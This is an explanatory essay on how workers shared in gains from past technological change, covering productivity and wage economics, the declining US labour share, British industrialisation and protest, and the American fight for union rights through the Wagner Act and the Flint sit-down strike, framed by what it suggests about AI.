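# Labour movements, redistribution and technological change: what workers won, how it was reversed, and what it suggests about AI

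## What does it mean for workers to share in the gains from machines?

In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of proposals for spreading the benefits of AI. It cited two periods of American reform as precedents. The Progressive Era, roughly the 1890s to the 1910s, brought early laws on working hours, factory safety and monopolies. The New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's programme of the 1930s, gave most workers in private industry a legal right to organise and created national old-age pensions and unemployment insurance. In a passage that Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI says these reforms "helped modernize the social contract" for an economy that mass production, electric power and the combustion engine had transformed.

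Machines began to transform British industry in the late eighteenth century and American industry in the nineteenth. Output per head rose enormously, and wages rose too in the long run, but many workers gained little for decades at a time. Some became much poorer, including Britain's handloom weavers, whose real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Workers later won a larger share of the gains through unions, labour law, social insurance and taxation. Political opponents then reversed much of this, most sharply in the United States.

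A union is an organisation through which workers act together over pay and conditions. In collective bargaining, an employer negotiates pay and conditions with its workers as a group, usually through a union. A strike is a joint refusal to work, meant to make holding out more expensive for the employer than settling. Social insurance means public schemes, usually funded by payroll contributions, that pay people who are old, ill or out of work. All of these influence who gets the gains from a machine, but the machine's effect on the value of a worker comes first.

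### Average and marginal productivity

Many economists have expected higher productivity to raise wages more or less by itself. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, call this idea the "productivity bandwagon" and argue that it confuses average productivity with marginal productivity. Average productivity is total output divided by the number of workers (or hours). Marginal productivity is the extra output from one more worker. Employers base hiring decisions on marginal productivity, because they lose money if they pay someone more than that person adds. If employers compete freely for staff, wages settle near marginal productivity.

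In an invented warehouse, ten packers dispatch 1,000 parcels a day, an average of 100 each. With one packer absent, the other nine would dispatch 920, so marginal productivity is 80. The owner then installs robots that fetch and sort, and the same ten packers dispatch 1,600 parcels a day, an average of 160. But losing one packer now reduces output by only 50 parcels, because the robots do most of the work and the other nine packers can cover much of what is left. Average productivity has risen by 60%, while the most the owner would pay to keep one more packer has fallen from the value of 80 parcels to the value of 50.

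The usual expectation that the two move together isn't baseless. It holds exactly in the formula for production that economics textbooks use most, the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = K^a × L^(1−a)

Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour and a is a fraction. The marginal product of labour is (1−a) × Y/L. This is a fixed fraction of the average product, Y/L, so whatever raises the average raises the marginal product in proportion. Acemoglu and Johnson give another case in which wages rise with productivity, where returns to scale are constant and capital costs the same however much firms buy. Labour is then the only scarce input, so workers receive the gains.

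Automation, meaning machines taking over tasks that people did before, breaks the link between output per worker and wages. It can be modelled simply as a rise in a, the weight of capital in production. Suppose there are two units of capital per worker and automation raises a from one third to one half. Output per worker rises from 1.26 to 1.41, while the marginal product of labour falls from 0.84 to 0.71. With eight units of capital per worker, the same change raises output per worker by 41%, from 2 to 2.83, and the marginal product, and so the wage, by 6%, from 1.33 to 1.41. So even in this simple model, automation can raise wages if there is enough productive machinery to go with it.

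### New tasks

Workers can also benefit outside such a formula. Cheaper production can expand an industry so much that it hires more people for the tasks it hasn't automated, though this depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Industries that supply complementary products may also grow. When machines made cotton yarn cheap in the late eighteenth century, hand weaving boomed because the yarn still had to be woven. Higher incomes can also create demand for unrelated goods. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that all of these effects can occur but deny that they must be large enough to make up for the work lost.

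Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on new tasks, meaning work for people that did not exist before a technology created it. Railways and heavy industry needed people for activities that nobody had done in 1800, and modern factories hired staff for design, repair, maintenance and clerical work. New tasks bring people back into production where machines can't yet replace them, which directly raises the marginal productivity of labour. Acemoglu and Johnson date the wide spread of such tasks in Britain to after about 1850. They treat the timing as partly a matter of choice, since inventors and firms can aim a technology at replacing workers or at giving them something new to do. It is hard to establish how far anyone could have steered nineteenth-century engineering in this way. The distinction matters either way, because two inventions with the same effect on output per hour can have opposite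 effects on the demand for workers.

### The labour share

The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers; the rest goes to owners of capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), calculates it for a sector by dividing labour compensation by the value of output. If wages equal marginal productivity, the labour share is marginal productivity divided by average productivity. If we ignore costs other than packers and robots, the labour share in the warehouse falls from 80% to about 31%. Automation lowers the labour share even where it raises wages, while new labour-intensive tasks raise it.

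The US labour share is now at a record low. It held roughly steady between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), with a high of 66.2% at the end of 1960 on the chart in Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a record low of 52.8% in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. In the third quarter, its index of the share (2017 = 100) fell from 94.4 to 93.7, which implies a share of about 52.4%. The Commerce Department divides pay and benefits by gross domestic income, a wider total, and gets 49.6% for the third quarter. On that measure, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third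 quarter* (2026).

Most of the fall in workers' share of income came too early to be an effect of AI. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, cites the economist Gregory Daco of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, who thinks that even the recent productivity gains predate AI. Economists also disagree about the cause of the long decline. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) lists weaker bargaining power, automation and changes in how business income is recorded as the rival explanations. Recording affects the measure because a business owner can often take the same earnings as salary or as profit, and only salary counts as labour income. A chief executive's salary also counts as labour income, so the share can hold steady while pay at the bottom stagnates.

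### Bargaining over the gain

So far, supply and demand have set the wage, without any bargaining. Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, argue that this assumption settles much of the debate about inequality before anyone looks at the evidence. They work at the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank with close ties to unions. If labour markets are competitive, a lasting change in relative wages has to come from a shift in supply or demand, and new technology is the obvious explanation. If employers have some power to set pay, then unions, minimum wages and labour law can also change it.

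The simplest way to write down a wage that depends on power is:

wage = r + b(y − r)

Here y is what the worker helps produce. The outside option, r, is what the worker gets if there is no agreement, such as the next best job or an unemployment benefit. Employers also have an outside option, but this version sets it at zero. The gain from working together is therefore y − r. Bargaining power, b, is the fraction of that gain the worker's side can secure, a number between 0 and 1. No worker accepts less than r, so the worker gets r plus a fraction b of the gain.

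Suppose a machine raises y from 100 to 150. Other employers buy the same machine and need fewer people, so the worker's next best job gets worse and r falls from 60 to 40.

| | Before the machine | After the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Output, y | 100 | 150 |
| Outside option, r | 60 | 40 |
| Gain from working together, y − r | 40 | 110 |
| Wage if b = 0.5 | 80 | 95 |
| Wage if b = 0.2 | 68 | 62 |

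The same machine gives one worker a raise and the other a pay cut. Rearranging the formula as wage = b × y + (1 − b) × r shows why. When a worker has little bargaining power, the wage depends mostly on the outside option. At b = 0.2, the extra output adds 10 to the wage, but the worse outside option takes away 16. The machine raises a worker's wage only if b is above about 0.29. Even the worker who gets the raise now takes home 63% of output, down from 80%, and would need a b of about 0.73 to keep the old share.

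Unemployment insurance raises r, and so does a labour market in which other jobs are easy to find. Unions raise b, and they also increase the output that workers can threaten to withhold from the marginal product to the total product. In the warehouse, once the robots arrive, the owner loses 50 parcels a day if one packer walks out. If all ten walk out and the robots can't run without them, the owner loses 1,600 a day, or 160 per packer. The union's threat weakens as the machines become able to run unattended.

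Technology can shift bargaining power as well as output. Acemoglu and Johnson point to tools that make monitoring cheaper, which can move part of the gain from workers to firms. Bivens and Zipperer agree that employers use technology this way, but they see the imbalance of power as the root problem and technology itself as largely neutral. Their best evidence is the late 1990s, when the internet spread, US productivity growth picked up sharply and most workers got substantial raises. They attribute the raises to unemployment falling low enough to improve workers' position, which means a higher r in the formula.

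That episode counts against the view that fast technological change must hurt workers, but it is weaker evidence that the type of technology doesn't matter. Bivens and Zipperer measure technological progress by output per hour, as is usual. Because this is an average, it can't distinguish a machine that replaces workers from one that creates new tasks for them.

The formula also leaves out the number of jobs. An employer who expects to hand over half the return on a machine may decide not to buy it, or build the next plant somewhere else. Critics of unions have long made similar arguments, and higher wages for the people who keep their jobs don't answer them.

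### How many American workers belong to unions

Nobody can observe b directly, so a common rough stand-in is union density, the share of employees who belong to a union. In the United States it was a little over one in ten in the early 1930s and rose steeply in the later 1930s and during the Second World War. It peaked at about a third in the mid-1950s, then began a long decline. The early figures rest largely on the unions' own membership records, so comparisons with modern survey data are approximate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Union Members — 2025* (2026), puts density at 20.1% in 1983, the first year of its comparable series, and at 10.0% in 2025. The 2025 figure is an eleven-month average because a government shutdown stopped the survey in October, but it is close to the 9.9% for 2024.

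Union membership fell from 17.7 million to 14.7 million between 1983 and 2025, while the number of employees grew from roughly 88 million to 147 million. Most of the drop in the share of employees in unions therefore came from new jobs without unions. In 2025, union contracts also covered 1.8 million employees who were not members, which brings the share with union representation to 11.2%.

Union density fell long before the labour share did. By 1983 density had dropped from about a third to a fifth, but the labour share was still in its post-war range and stayed there for roughly two more decades. Anyone who blames the fall in the labour share on the decline of unions has to explain that delay. The delay is less of a problem for the separate claim that unions narrowed pay gaps between workers, since those gaps can widen without any change in labour's total share.

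Union membership also varies widely by sector. The rate is 32.9% in government and 5.9% in the private sector, and about half of all union members now work in government. Within the private sector, the rate is 17.8% in utilities and 13.6% in transport and warehousing, but only 1.3% in professional and technical services, 1.2% in insurance and 0.8% in finance. The office workers whose tasks today's AI systems can most readily take on therefore have almost no unions to bargain for them.

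## What happened to British workers before they could bargain or vote?

### Spinning and weaving

Spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took more than 50,000 hours in the early eighteenth century. By about 1795 the newest machines had cut this to 300 hours, according to figures cited by Acemoglu and Johnson. The cheap yarn set off a boom in hand weaving, which was easy to learn and needed little equipment. Many former spinners took it up at home. Weavers earned so much between about 1780 and 1800 that many economists of the time came to expect every new machine to be equally painless.

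This was too optimistic even about spinning. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that about 700,000 people in Britain, or 8% of the population, spun by hand around 1770, nearly all of them women. Cotton weaving could take in only a fraction of them, since it employed 108,000 people at handlooms in 1788 and 184,000 in 1806. Nobody collected unemployment statistics, so Schneider compared the writer Arthur Young's reports from about 1770 with parishes' replies to a survey of poor relief in 1834. Among the places that appear in both, almost all had work for women in 1770, but half reported little or irregular work for them by 1834. Rural areas had other troubles by then, but a number of parishes named the loss of spinning without being asked about it. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, argue that job losses on this scale may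 make the period the only real precedent for the automation that technologists now predict.

Handloom weavers' pay fell next, from an average of 240 pence (£1) a week in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, while pay in cotton factories stayed near 120 pence. Yet the number of handloom weavers grew to 240,000 by 1820 and was about the same in 1831. Cotton factories added only 36,000 jobs between 1806 and 1820, and their owners often preferred to hire women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Factory owners also had an understanding that they wouldn't hire workers who had quit another local employer. Some weavers chose to keep working at home because they could set their own hours and work alongside their families.

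These figures are rougher than modern statistics. Weavers earned a set rate per piece and seem to have worked longer days as the rate fell, so their weekly earnings may have dropped less than the series suggests. Much of the other evidence comes from parliamentary inquiries that followed the weavers' petitions, so witnesses had a reason to exaggerate. But observers with no sympathy for the weavers described the same collapse. In a separate series for the area near Colne, in Lancashire, a weaving family of six earned 52 shillings a week in 1814 and about 23 in 1820.

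Most of the fall in handloom weavers' pay came before the power loom was common. In 1820 Britain had about 14,000 power looms, and cotton factories employed only 11,000 people in weaving. Overcrowding in a trade that anyone could enter probably explains much of the fall, and most weavers were already poor when the power loom arrived. After 1820 the power loom improved quickly. By the mid-1820s it was up to seven and a half times as fast as a handloom, and by 1833 there were at least 100,000 of them. The power loom then destroyed the handloom trade. Handloom weavers' pay had fallen to 75 pence by 1830, and only 40,000 of them were left in 1850.

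### Engels' pause

Weavers were a small part of the workforce, and what happened to wages in general is harder to establish. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, reports that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12%. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. The pause is named after Friedrich Engels, whose book on the misery of the English working class appeared in 1845, around the time wages began to catch up. During the pause the labour share fell from about 60% of national income to about half, while the profit share rose from about 20% to over 40%.

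Allen explains both the pause and its end by the supply of capital. The new technology needed machines and factories, and a growing urban population needed housing. Workers saved almost nothing, so the money for investment had to come from capitalists and landowners. Allen estimates that

I = (0.196 × profit share + 0.138 × rent share) × Y

where I is investment and Y is national income. If profits and rents each take 20% of income, investment is 6.7% of income. If profits take 40% and rents 10%, it is 9.2%. Higher profits thus paid for more capital, but for decades there was too little of it for the new technology and the growing workforce, and its owners took most of the gains. Around mid-century the stock of capital caught up, and wages then rose with output. When Allen reruns the model without population growth, the pause disappears, because there are fewer new workers to house and equip.

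The economic historian Gregory Clark disputes the pause. Clark's figures for money wages are close to the ones Allen uses, but Clark finds a larger fall in the cost of living after 1815, so real wages rise by 51% between 1815 and 1851 on Clark's figures and by 25% on Allen's. Much of the disagreement is about the price of bread. Clark infers it from the price of wheat, on the grounds that the quality of loaves may have changed. Allen uses recorded prices for a standard loaf whose quality was fixed by law, which is better evidence unless bakers routinely broke the law. Acemoglu and Johnson also side with Allen. Clark also believes that output grew more slowly than most historians think, which would make workers the main winners of industrialisation. But when Allen puts Clark's wage series in the model, he still finds a pause, though a milder one.

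### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the time, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He retracted this in 1821, in a new chapter of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* quotes his new view that a cause that raises the country's net revenue may also "render the population redundant, and deteriorate the condition of the labourer".

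In Ricardo's example, a capitalist has £13,000 a year to spend on employing workers. One year, half of the workers build a machine instead of producing food and other necessities. The capitalist is no poorer, because the machine is worth as much as the goods those workers would have made. But the next year only £5,500 is left for employing people, so more than half of the workers lose their jobs. Ricardo still opposed discouraging machinery in Britain, because he expected capital to move abroad in response. He also thought the owners' extra income could lead to more saving and eventually more jobs, which is close to Allen's account of how the pause ended.

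No document records why Ricardo changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think he was probably responding to events, since he entered Parliament in 1819, sat on a committee on poor relief and heard about the weavers' distress. But the economist John Barton had put a similar argument to him in 1817, which Ricardo rejected at the time.

### Petitions, machine-breaking and the law

Workers had few legal ways to press for better pay or conditions. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime for them to join together for higher pay or shorter hours, punishable by up to three months in prison. The 1800 act also banned agreements among employers, but the authorities did not enforce that part. Parliament repealed the acts in 1824. An 1825 law allowed unions to bargain over pay and hours, but its vague offences of "molesting" and "obstructing" others made most strikes risky. A worker who quit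 mid-contract could still go to prison, while an employer who broke a contract faced only a civil claim.

Workers could not change this by voting. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and Manchester, the centre of the cotton trade, had no member of Parliament of its own, while Dunwich, a port that had mostly fallen into the sea, had two. Weavers petitioned for a minimum wage, but a bill to create one failed in the Commons in 1808. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand parliamentary reform. Cavalry charged the crowd and killed up to 18 people, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

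Other workers broke machines. The Luddites, named after a mythical leader called Ned Ludd, began in 1811 among the stocking-knitters of Nottinghamshire. Most of the knitting frames they smashed were of a familiar kind, and they objected that employers used them to make shoddy goods at low rates of pay. In Yorkshire and Lancashire, Luddites attacked newer machines that replaced skilled workers. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called such attacks "collective bargaining by riot", because workers without a legal union could still make it expensive for an employer to refuse their demands. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813.

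The largest wave of unrest came from farm workers. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, provided up to half of their winter income, and a horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive. In more than 3,000 incidents from August 1830, labourers burned barns and hayricks, smashed threshing machines and sent threats signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing". Courts passed 252 death sentences, though the government commuted most of them.

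In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused these Swing riots. They used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to identify which of 9,674 parishes had the machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a machine and 13.6% of those without. They also used soil as a natural experiment, since farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Early machines were worth using only for wheat, which farmers tended to grow on lighter soils. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots in 1830, but no more unrest than others in earlier decades.

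This is good evidence that the machines caused riots, but weaker evidence of how many. The simple comparison links each extra machine to about 0.4 more riots, while the soil method links it to more than six. Caprettini and Voth attribute much of the difference to machines missing from their records. The records did miss most machines, since only 11% of the parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines had advertised one. The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes near industrial towns, where workers could leave for other jobs and so had a better outside option in the wage formula. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. An earlier discussion-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* also reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the riot areas,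 but the published article's conclusions don't include this finding.

Chartism, the mass movement that followed, asked for votes for all men, secret ballots and other reforms of Parliament. Its 1839 petition carried about 1.3 million signatures, and its 1842 petition more than 3 million. The Commons voted by large majorities not to hear the petitioners. A third petition failed in 1848, and the movement faded.

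### What Parliament conceded

The Reform Act of 1832 gave seats to Manchester and other industrial towns and extended the vote to more of the middle class, raising the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%. The new Parliament passed a Factory Act in 1833, which banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, limited the hours of older children and teenagers, and created inspectors to enforce the rules. In 1847 another act set a ten-hour day for women and teenagers in textile mills. Almost no factory workers could vote when these laws passed, and the laws owed a good deal to religious campaigners and to landowners who were happy to regulate manufacturers. But the Parliament that passed the 1833 act also made poor relief much harsher in 1834 to push able-bodied people off it, which left workers with less to fall back on if they refused or left a job.

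In 1867 a second Reform Act gave the vote to most male householders in towns and roughly doubled the electorate. Both main parties now had reason to compete for working men's support. In 1871 a Liberal government gave unions legal status and protected their funds, but it kept harsh penalties for picketing. In 1875 a Conservative government legalised peaceful picketing, stopped prosecutors from treating an ordinary strike as a criminal conspiracy and stopped the jailing of workers for breaking an employment contract. In 1884 another act extended the vote to householders in the countryside, including many farm labourers. About four in ten men, and all women, still could not vote in parliamentary elections.

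The courts then reversed some of the unions' gains. In 1901 the House of Lords, acting as the highest court, ruled that the Taff Vale Railway could sue a union for its losses in a strike, and the union had to pay £23,000 in damages. Many unions responded by backing the new Labour Party, which won 29 seats in 1906. That year the Liberal government, with Labour support, passed the Trade Disputes Act, which protected unions from such claims. Critics, including the constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey, objected that it freed unions from laws that bound everyone else. Governments after 1979 narrowed the protection.

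The National Insurance Act of 1911 created national social insurance. Its health insurance gave workers medical care and sick pay, for which a male worker paid 4 pence a week, his employer 3 and the state 2. Unemployment insurance covered about 2.25 million workers in trades such as building, shipbuilding and engineering, and paid 7 shillings a week for up to 15 weeks a year. The benefit was well below a labourer's wage, but it let someone who had lost a job wait a little longer for a decent one.

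### Did fear of revolution widen the vote?

Earl Grey, the prime minister who carried the 1832 Reform Act, told the House of Lords that its purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) summarises a theory that the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson later built on this idea. In their theory, rulers who face an uprising can promise higher wages or poor relief, but protesters find it hard to stay organised, so they have reason to expect the rulers to break the promise once the danger has passed. The vote is harder to take back, so rulers extend it when they fear revolution and nobody would believe a promise of smaller concessions.

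Aidt and Franck counted the Swing riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. The riots peaked between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, the second of which was close to a referendum on reform. Pro-reform candidates gained more in constituencies with more riots nearby. The riots spread along the roads from Kent, so Aidt and Franck also used each constituency's travel time from the first outbreak to isolate the riots' effect. On their lowest estimate, the riots account for about half of the reformers' gains. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution also led to reform elsewhere in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa.

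Members of Parliament seem to have responded to different pressures. In March 1831, before that election, the reform bill survived a Commons vote by 302 to 301. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck compared members' votes with events in their constituencies. They found that rural riots made no difference. Violence in towns had some influence, but petitions and peaceful meetings mattered more, and members from counties that stood to gain seats were more likely to support the bill. Many members did not live in their constituencies, which may be why riots there influenced voters but not them.

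Both studies compare places, so neither can detect a fear that everyone in Parliament shared. They also stop before the last stage of the Reform Bill, when the House of Lords gave way only after riots in industrial towns in May 1832 and the king's promise to create enough new lords to pass it.

The theory is weaker at explaining who got the vote and when. The farm labourers who rioted in 1830 got nothing from the 1832 act, and most were dead by the time the 1884 act gave many farm labourers the vote. Chartism was a much larger movement, but it did not win workers the vote. The 1867 act came in calmer times, although a crowd had torn down the railings of Hyde Park the year before. Competition between the parties explains much of why it passed. Defenders of the theory can answer that in 1832 the elite split the middle class from the workers, and that the Chartists failed because they had lost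 these allies. That is plausible, but it explains why rulers shared power with property owners better than why they later shared it with workers.

### Why did wages rise in the end?

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that British workers did better after about 1850 because new tasks raised the demand for labour, and because votes and unions helped workers claim a share of the gains. The timing suggests that demand started the rise. On Allen's figures, real wages began to grow between 1830 and 1860, before working men had the vote and while unions were small and legally weak. Even in the early 1890s, only about one worker in ten belonged to a union.

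Allen's model supports the same conclusion. It contains no unions, votes or labour laws, yet wages in it start to rise at the right time. But it also leaves out new tasks, and wages rise because capital catches up with technology. Acemoglu and Johnson support their case for new tasks with examples but don't measure how many there were, so it is hard to say how much new tasks added to wages.

Bargaining power more plausibly explains part of the later gains. Between 1860 and 1900 real wages grew by 1.61% a year and output per worker by 1.03%, so workers were regaining a larger share of income as they gained votes and legal unions. Cheap American grain and mass emigration also helped them, though Allen considers both secondary to capital and technology. The labour share then slipped again in the decade before 1914, when unions were growing fast and had more legal protection than ever.

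Wage figures also leave out much of what workers fought for, including shorter days, an end to work for young children, and sick pay. Laws are the most direct explanation for these changes.

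## How did American workers win a legal right to bargain?

Most white men in the United States could vote decades before British workers could, but this did not give them a right to bargain. Although unions were legal, until the 1930s most employers could refuse to deal with them, dismiss workers who joined and often get a judge to stop a strike. Most unions belonged to the American Federation of Labor (AFL), which mainly organised skilled workers by craft.

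### Injunctions, troops and "yellow-dog" contracts

A labour injunction is a court order that forbids strikers to do particular things, such as picketing a plant or urging others to join them. Forbath, in *Injunctions, Labor*, counts at least 4,300 of them between 1880 and 1930 and estimates that by the 1920s they limited a quarter of strikes. Courts accepted strikes over pay at a single workplace, but not strikes to make an employer recognise a union or to support workers elsewhere. An employer could take a few sworn statements to a judge and get a temporary order within hours, before the union knew about it. The same judge tried anyone accused of disobeying, without a jury. State legislatures and Congress passed about forty laws to restrict injunctions, and courts struck down at least 25 of them.

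RealClearPolicy's *The Labor Myth of Government by Injunction* (2019), by a lawyer with 30 years in the field, disputes that federal courts routinely stopped peaceful strikes. Forbath's totals don't settle this, because they combine state with federal courts and peaceful with violent strikes. Even in the 1920s, most strikes went ahead without an injunction, but judges issued them most often in railway strikes and large strikes for recognition, where unions had the most to gain.

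The Pullman strike of 1894 was the best-known case. The Pullman company, which built railway carriages near Chicago, cut wages but not the rents on its workers' houses. Members of the American Railway Union across the country refused to handle its carriages, and the federal government responded with troops and injunctions. One injunction, in Indiana, covered the union and 49 named people. It stayed in force until September 1898, four years after the strike collapsed (Berman 2025, *Labor and the Sherman Act*). Thirty-four people died in the strike, and the union's president, Eugene Debs, went to jail for six months.

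In 1914, striking coal miners were living in tents at Ludlow, Colorado, after the mine owners evicted them from company houses. The state militia fired on the camp with rifles and machine guns, killing five men and a boy, and two women and eleven children died when the tents burned. At Herrin, Illinois, in 1922, company guards shot three strikers dead, and the strikers then killed 19 of the company's guards, officials and replacement workers. More than 1,000 people died in American strikes between 1877 and 1947.

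Many employers also made new workers sign a promise not to join a union. Unions called these promises yellow-dog contracts. In 1917 the Supreme Court let a coal company use them to get an injunction against organisers trying to recruit its miners.

### Mass production

The AFL's craft unions were strong because employers couldn't easily replace their members' skills. A car factory employed thousands of people, most of whom belonged to no recognised craft. Their jobs took days or weeks to learn, so the company could replace any one of them quickly. Hourly pay was good, but layoffs were so frequent that half of all car workers earned less than $1,000 in 1934.

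Mass production also gave these workers a new kind of leverage. They worked side by side under the same rules, and a stoppage at one plant making bodies or engines could halt assembly across the country. To use this leverage they needed an industrial union, one open to everyone in an industry whatever their job. Most AFL leaders were reluctant to build such unions.

### The laws of 1932 to 1935

President Herbert Hoover, a Republican, signed the Norris-LaGuardia Act in March 1932. The act, codified in the U.S. Code as *Jurisdiction of Courts in Matters Affecting Employer and Employee* (2018), describes the worker without a union as "commonly helpless to exercise actual liberty of contract". It made yellow-dog contracts unenforceable in federal courts. It also stopped federal judges from forbidding people to strike, join a union, pay strike benefits or picket peacefully. A judge could still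 act against violence or fraud, but normally only after hearing witnesses from both sides in open court. The act did not bind state courts, and employers could still dismiss union members and refuse to bargain.

The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 went further on paper. It let each industry write a code that limited competition, and section 7(a) required every code to recognise workers' right to organise and bargain. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2014) describes the act as mainly a pro-business measure. According to Teaching American History's *Speech on the National Labor Relations Act* (1935), union leaders complained that many employers ignored section 7(a) or set up management-controlled company unions. The boards that heard disputes could not effectively enforce their decisions.

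Workers tried to enforce the promise themselves. Nearly 1.5 million went on strike in 1934. Car-parts workers in Toledo, truck drivers in Minneapolis and dockers in San Francisco won major concessions after clashes in which police or soldiers killed strikers or their supporters. Other San Francisco unions joined the dockers in a four-day general strike that shut down much of the city. But a strike by about 400,000 textile workers that September failed, and many mills refused to take the strikers back.

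Senator Robert Wagner of New York introduced the National Labor Relations Act, usually called the Wagner Act, in February 1935. The Senate passed it in May. Later that month the Supreme Court struck down the recovery act, including section 7(a). The House passed Wagner's bill in June, and President Roosevelt, who had given it little help until late May, signed it on 5 July. The act created the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), whose job was to enforce workers' rights, not to mediate disputes (NLRB, *1935 passage of the Wagner Act*).

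### How the Wagner Act works

The *National Labor Relations Act, 1935*, reprinted by Ruhr University Bochum, gave employees the right to form unions, bargain through representatives they chose, and act together, including by striking. It covered most private employers whose business affected trade between states, but excluded government, railway, farm and domestic workers. Congress has since amended the Act, most heavily through the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, but its basic procedure survives.

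A union normally begins by signing up supporters and petitioning the labour board. The board then decides on the bargaining unit, the group of jobs that will vote and bargain together. This can be a whole company, one plant, one craft or some other part of the workforce. The choice of unit can determine whether the union wins. Suppose a plant has 100 toolmakers, of whom 80 want a certain union, and 900 assembly workers, of whom 300 want it. The union would lose a vote of the whole plant by 620 to 380, but win a vote of the toolmakers alone by 80 to 20.

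The board can then hold a secret ballot. The 1935 text also allowed "any other suitable method", such as counting signed membership cards. A union with majority support becomes the exclusive representative of everyone in the unit, including those who voted against it. The employer must bargain with that union over pay, hours and conditions, and can't make a deal with a rival group instead. But neither side has to agree, and if talks fail, the workers' main way to press their demands is still to strike.

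The Act also bans what it calls unfair labour practices. An employer may not:

- interfere with or coerce workers who use their rights under the Act
- dominate or finance a union, which outlawed company unions
- discriminate in hiring, firing or conditions to discourage union membership
- punish a worker for filing a charge or testifying
- refuse to bargain with the union that the majority has chosen

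If the board finds a violation after a hearing, it can order the employer to stop and to reinstate dismissed workers, with or without back pay. It can't impose fines. If an employer ignores an order, the board must ask a federal appeals court to enforce it. The court has to accept the board's findings of fact if there is evidence for them.

In the earlier wage formula, the Act raises bargaining power, b, by making it harder for an employer to break up the group that threatens to strike. It doesn't set the wage or the outside option.

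### Objections to the Act

Employers objected that the Act's list of unfair practices applied only to them. A union that threatened workers into joining did not violate the Act, though it might break other laws. Wagner's supporters could answer that the imbalance was deliberate, since the Act's stated purpose was to restore "equality of bargaining power".

Critics also objected that the board both prosecuted and judged cases. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, quotes a later version of this complaint, that the board became "prosecutor, judge, and jury, all in one". Courts could review the board's decisions, but this only partly addressed the complaint because they had to defer to the board on the facts. The Mackinac Center also says the Act helped cause the sharp recession of 1937–38, though most economists put more weight on cuts in federal spending and tighter monetary policy.

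Majority rule raised a question about individual freedom, because a worker who wanted no union could end up with one as sole representative. The 1935 Act also allowed contracts that made union membership a condition of the job. The usual defence of majority rule was that without it, an employer could play several small groups of workers against each other, as companies had done under section 7(a).

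Some opposition came from the labour movement and the left. Roger Baldwin, who ran the American Civil Liberties Union, feared that a government board would control unions. The AFL supported the bill but later turned on the board, complaining that it favoured industrial unions by choosing whole plants as bargaining units. The NLRB's *1935 Enforcement of the Wagner Act* describes this hostility, unlike that of employers, as unexpected.

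### Flint and the Supreme Court

Many employers disregarded the Act at first because they expected the Supreme Court to strike it down. Meanwhile, in 1935, John L. Lewis of the mineworkers and Sidney Hillman of the clothing workers led the founding of the Committee for Industrial Organization (CIO) to unionise mass-production industries. It soon split from the AFL and became the Congress of Industrial Organizations.

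General Motors was an early target. It had paid detective agencies $994,855.68 between January 1934 and July 1936, according to The Spectator's (1937) report on hearings held by Robert La Follette's Senate committee. The agencies placed spies in unions as ordinary members and, where they could, as officers. Pinkerton, one of the agencies, told the committee that 132 of its employees belonged to unions and that six were union presidents. In Flint, Michigan, the centre of General Motors' operations, union membership fell from 26,000 to 122. Many members had already lost faith after Roosevelt brokered a weak settlement for car workers in 1934, though The Spectator attributes the whole collapse to spies.

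*La Follette Civil Liberties Committee Hearings* adds that companies stockpiled tear gas and submachine guns. Business critics accused the senators of rigging the hearings in favour of labour. Maney agrees that the senators sympathised with workers but reports that most commentators thought the procedure fair. The companies' witnesses also admitted to much of the spying.

On 30 December 1936, members of the United Auto Workers, a CIO union, began a sit-down strike at two Fisher Body plants in Flint, stopping work and staying inside. In an ordinary strike, the company could bring in replacements and police could clear the pickets from the gates. Sit-down strikers occupied the places where replacements would have to work, and removing them by force risked damaging expensive machinery, so a small group could stop a very large company. Romer (1937) reported in *Profile of General Motors* that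 sit-downs at five plants had practically paralysed production.

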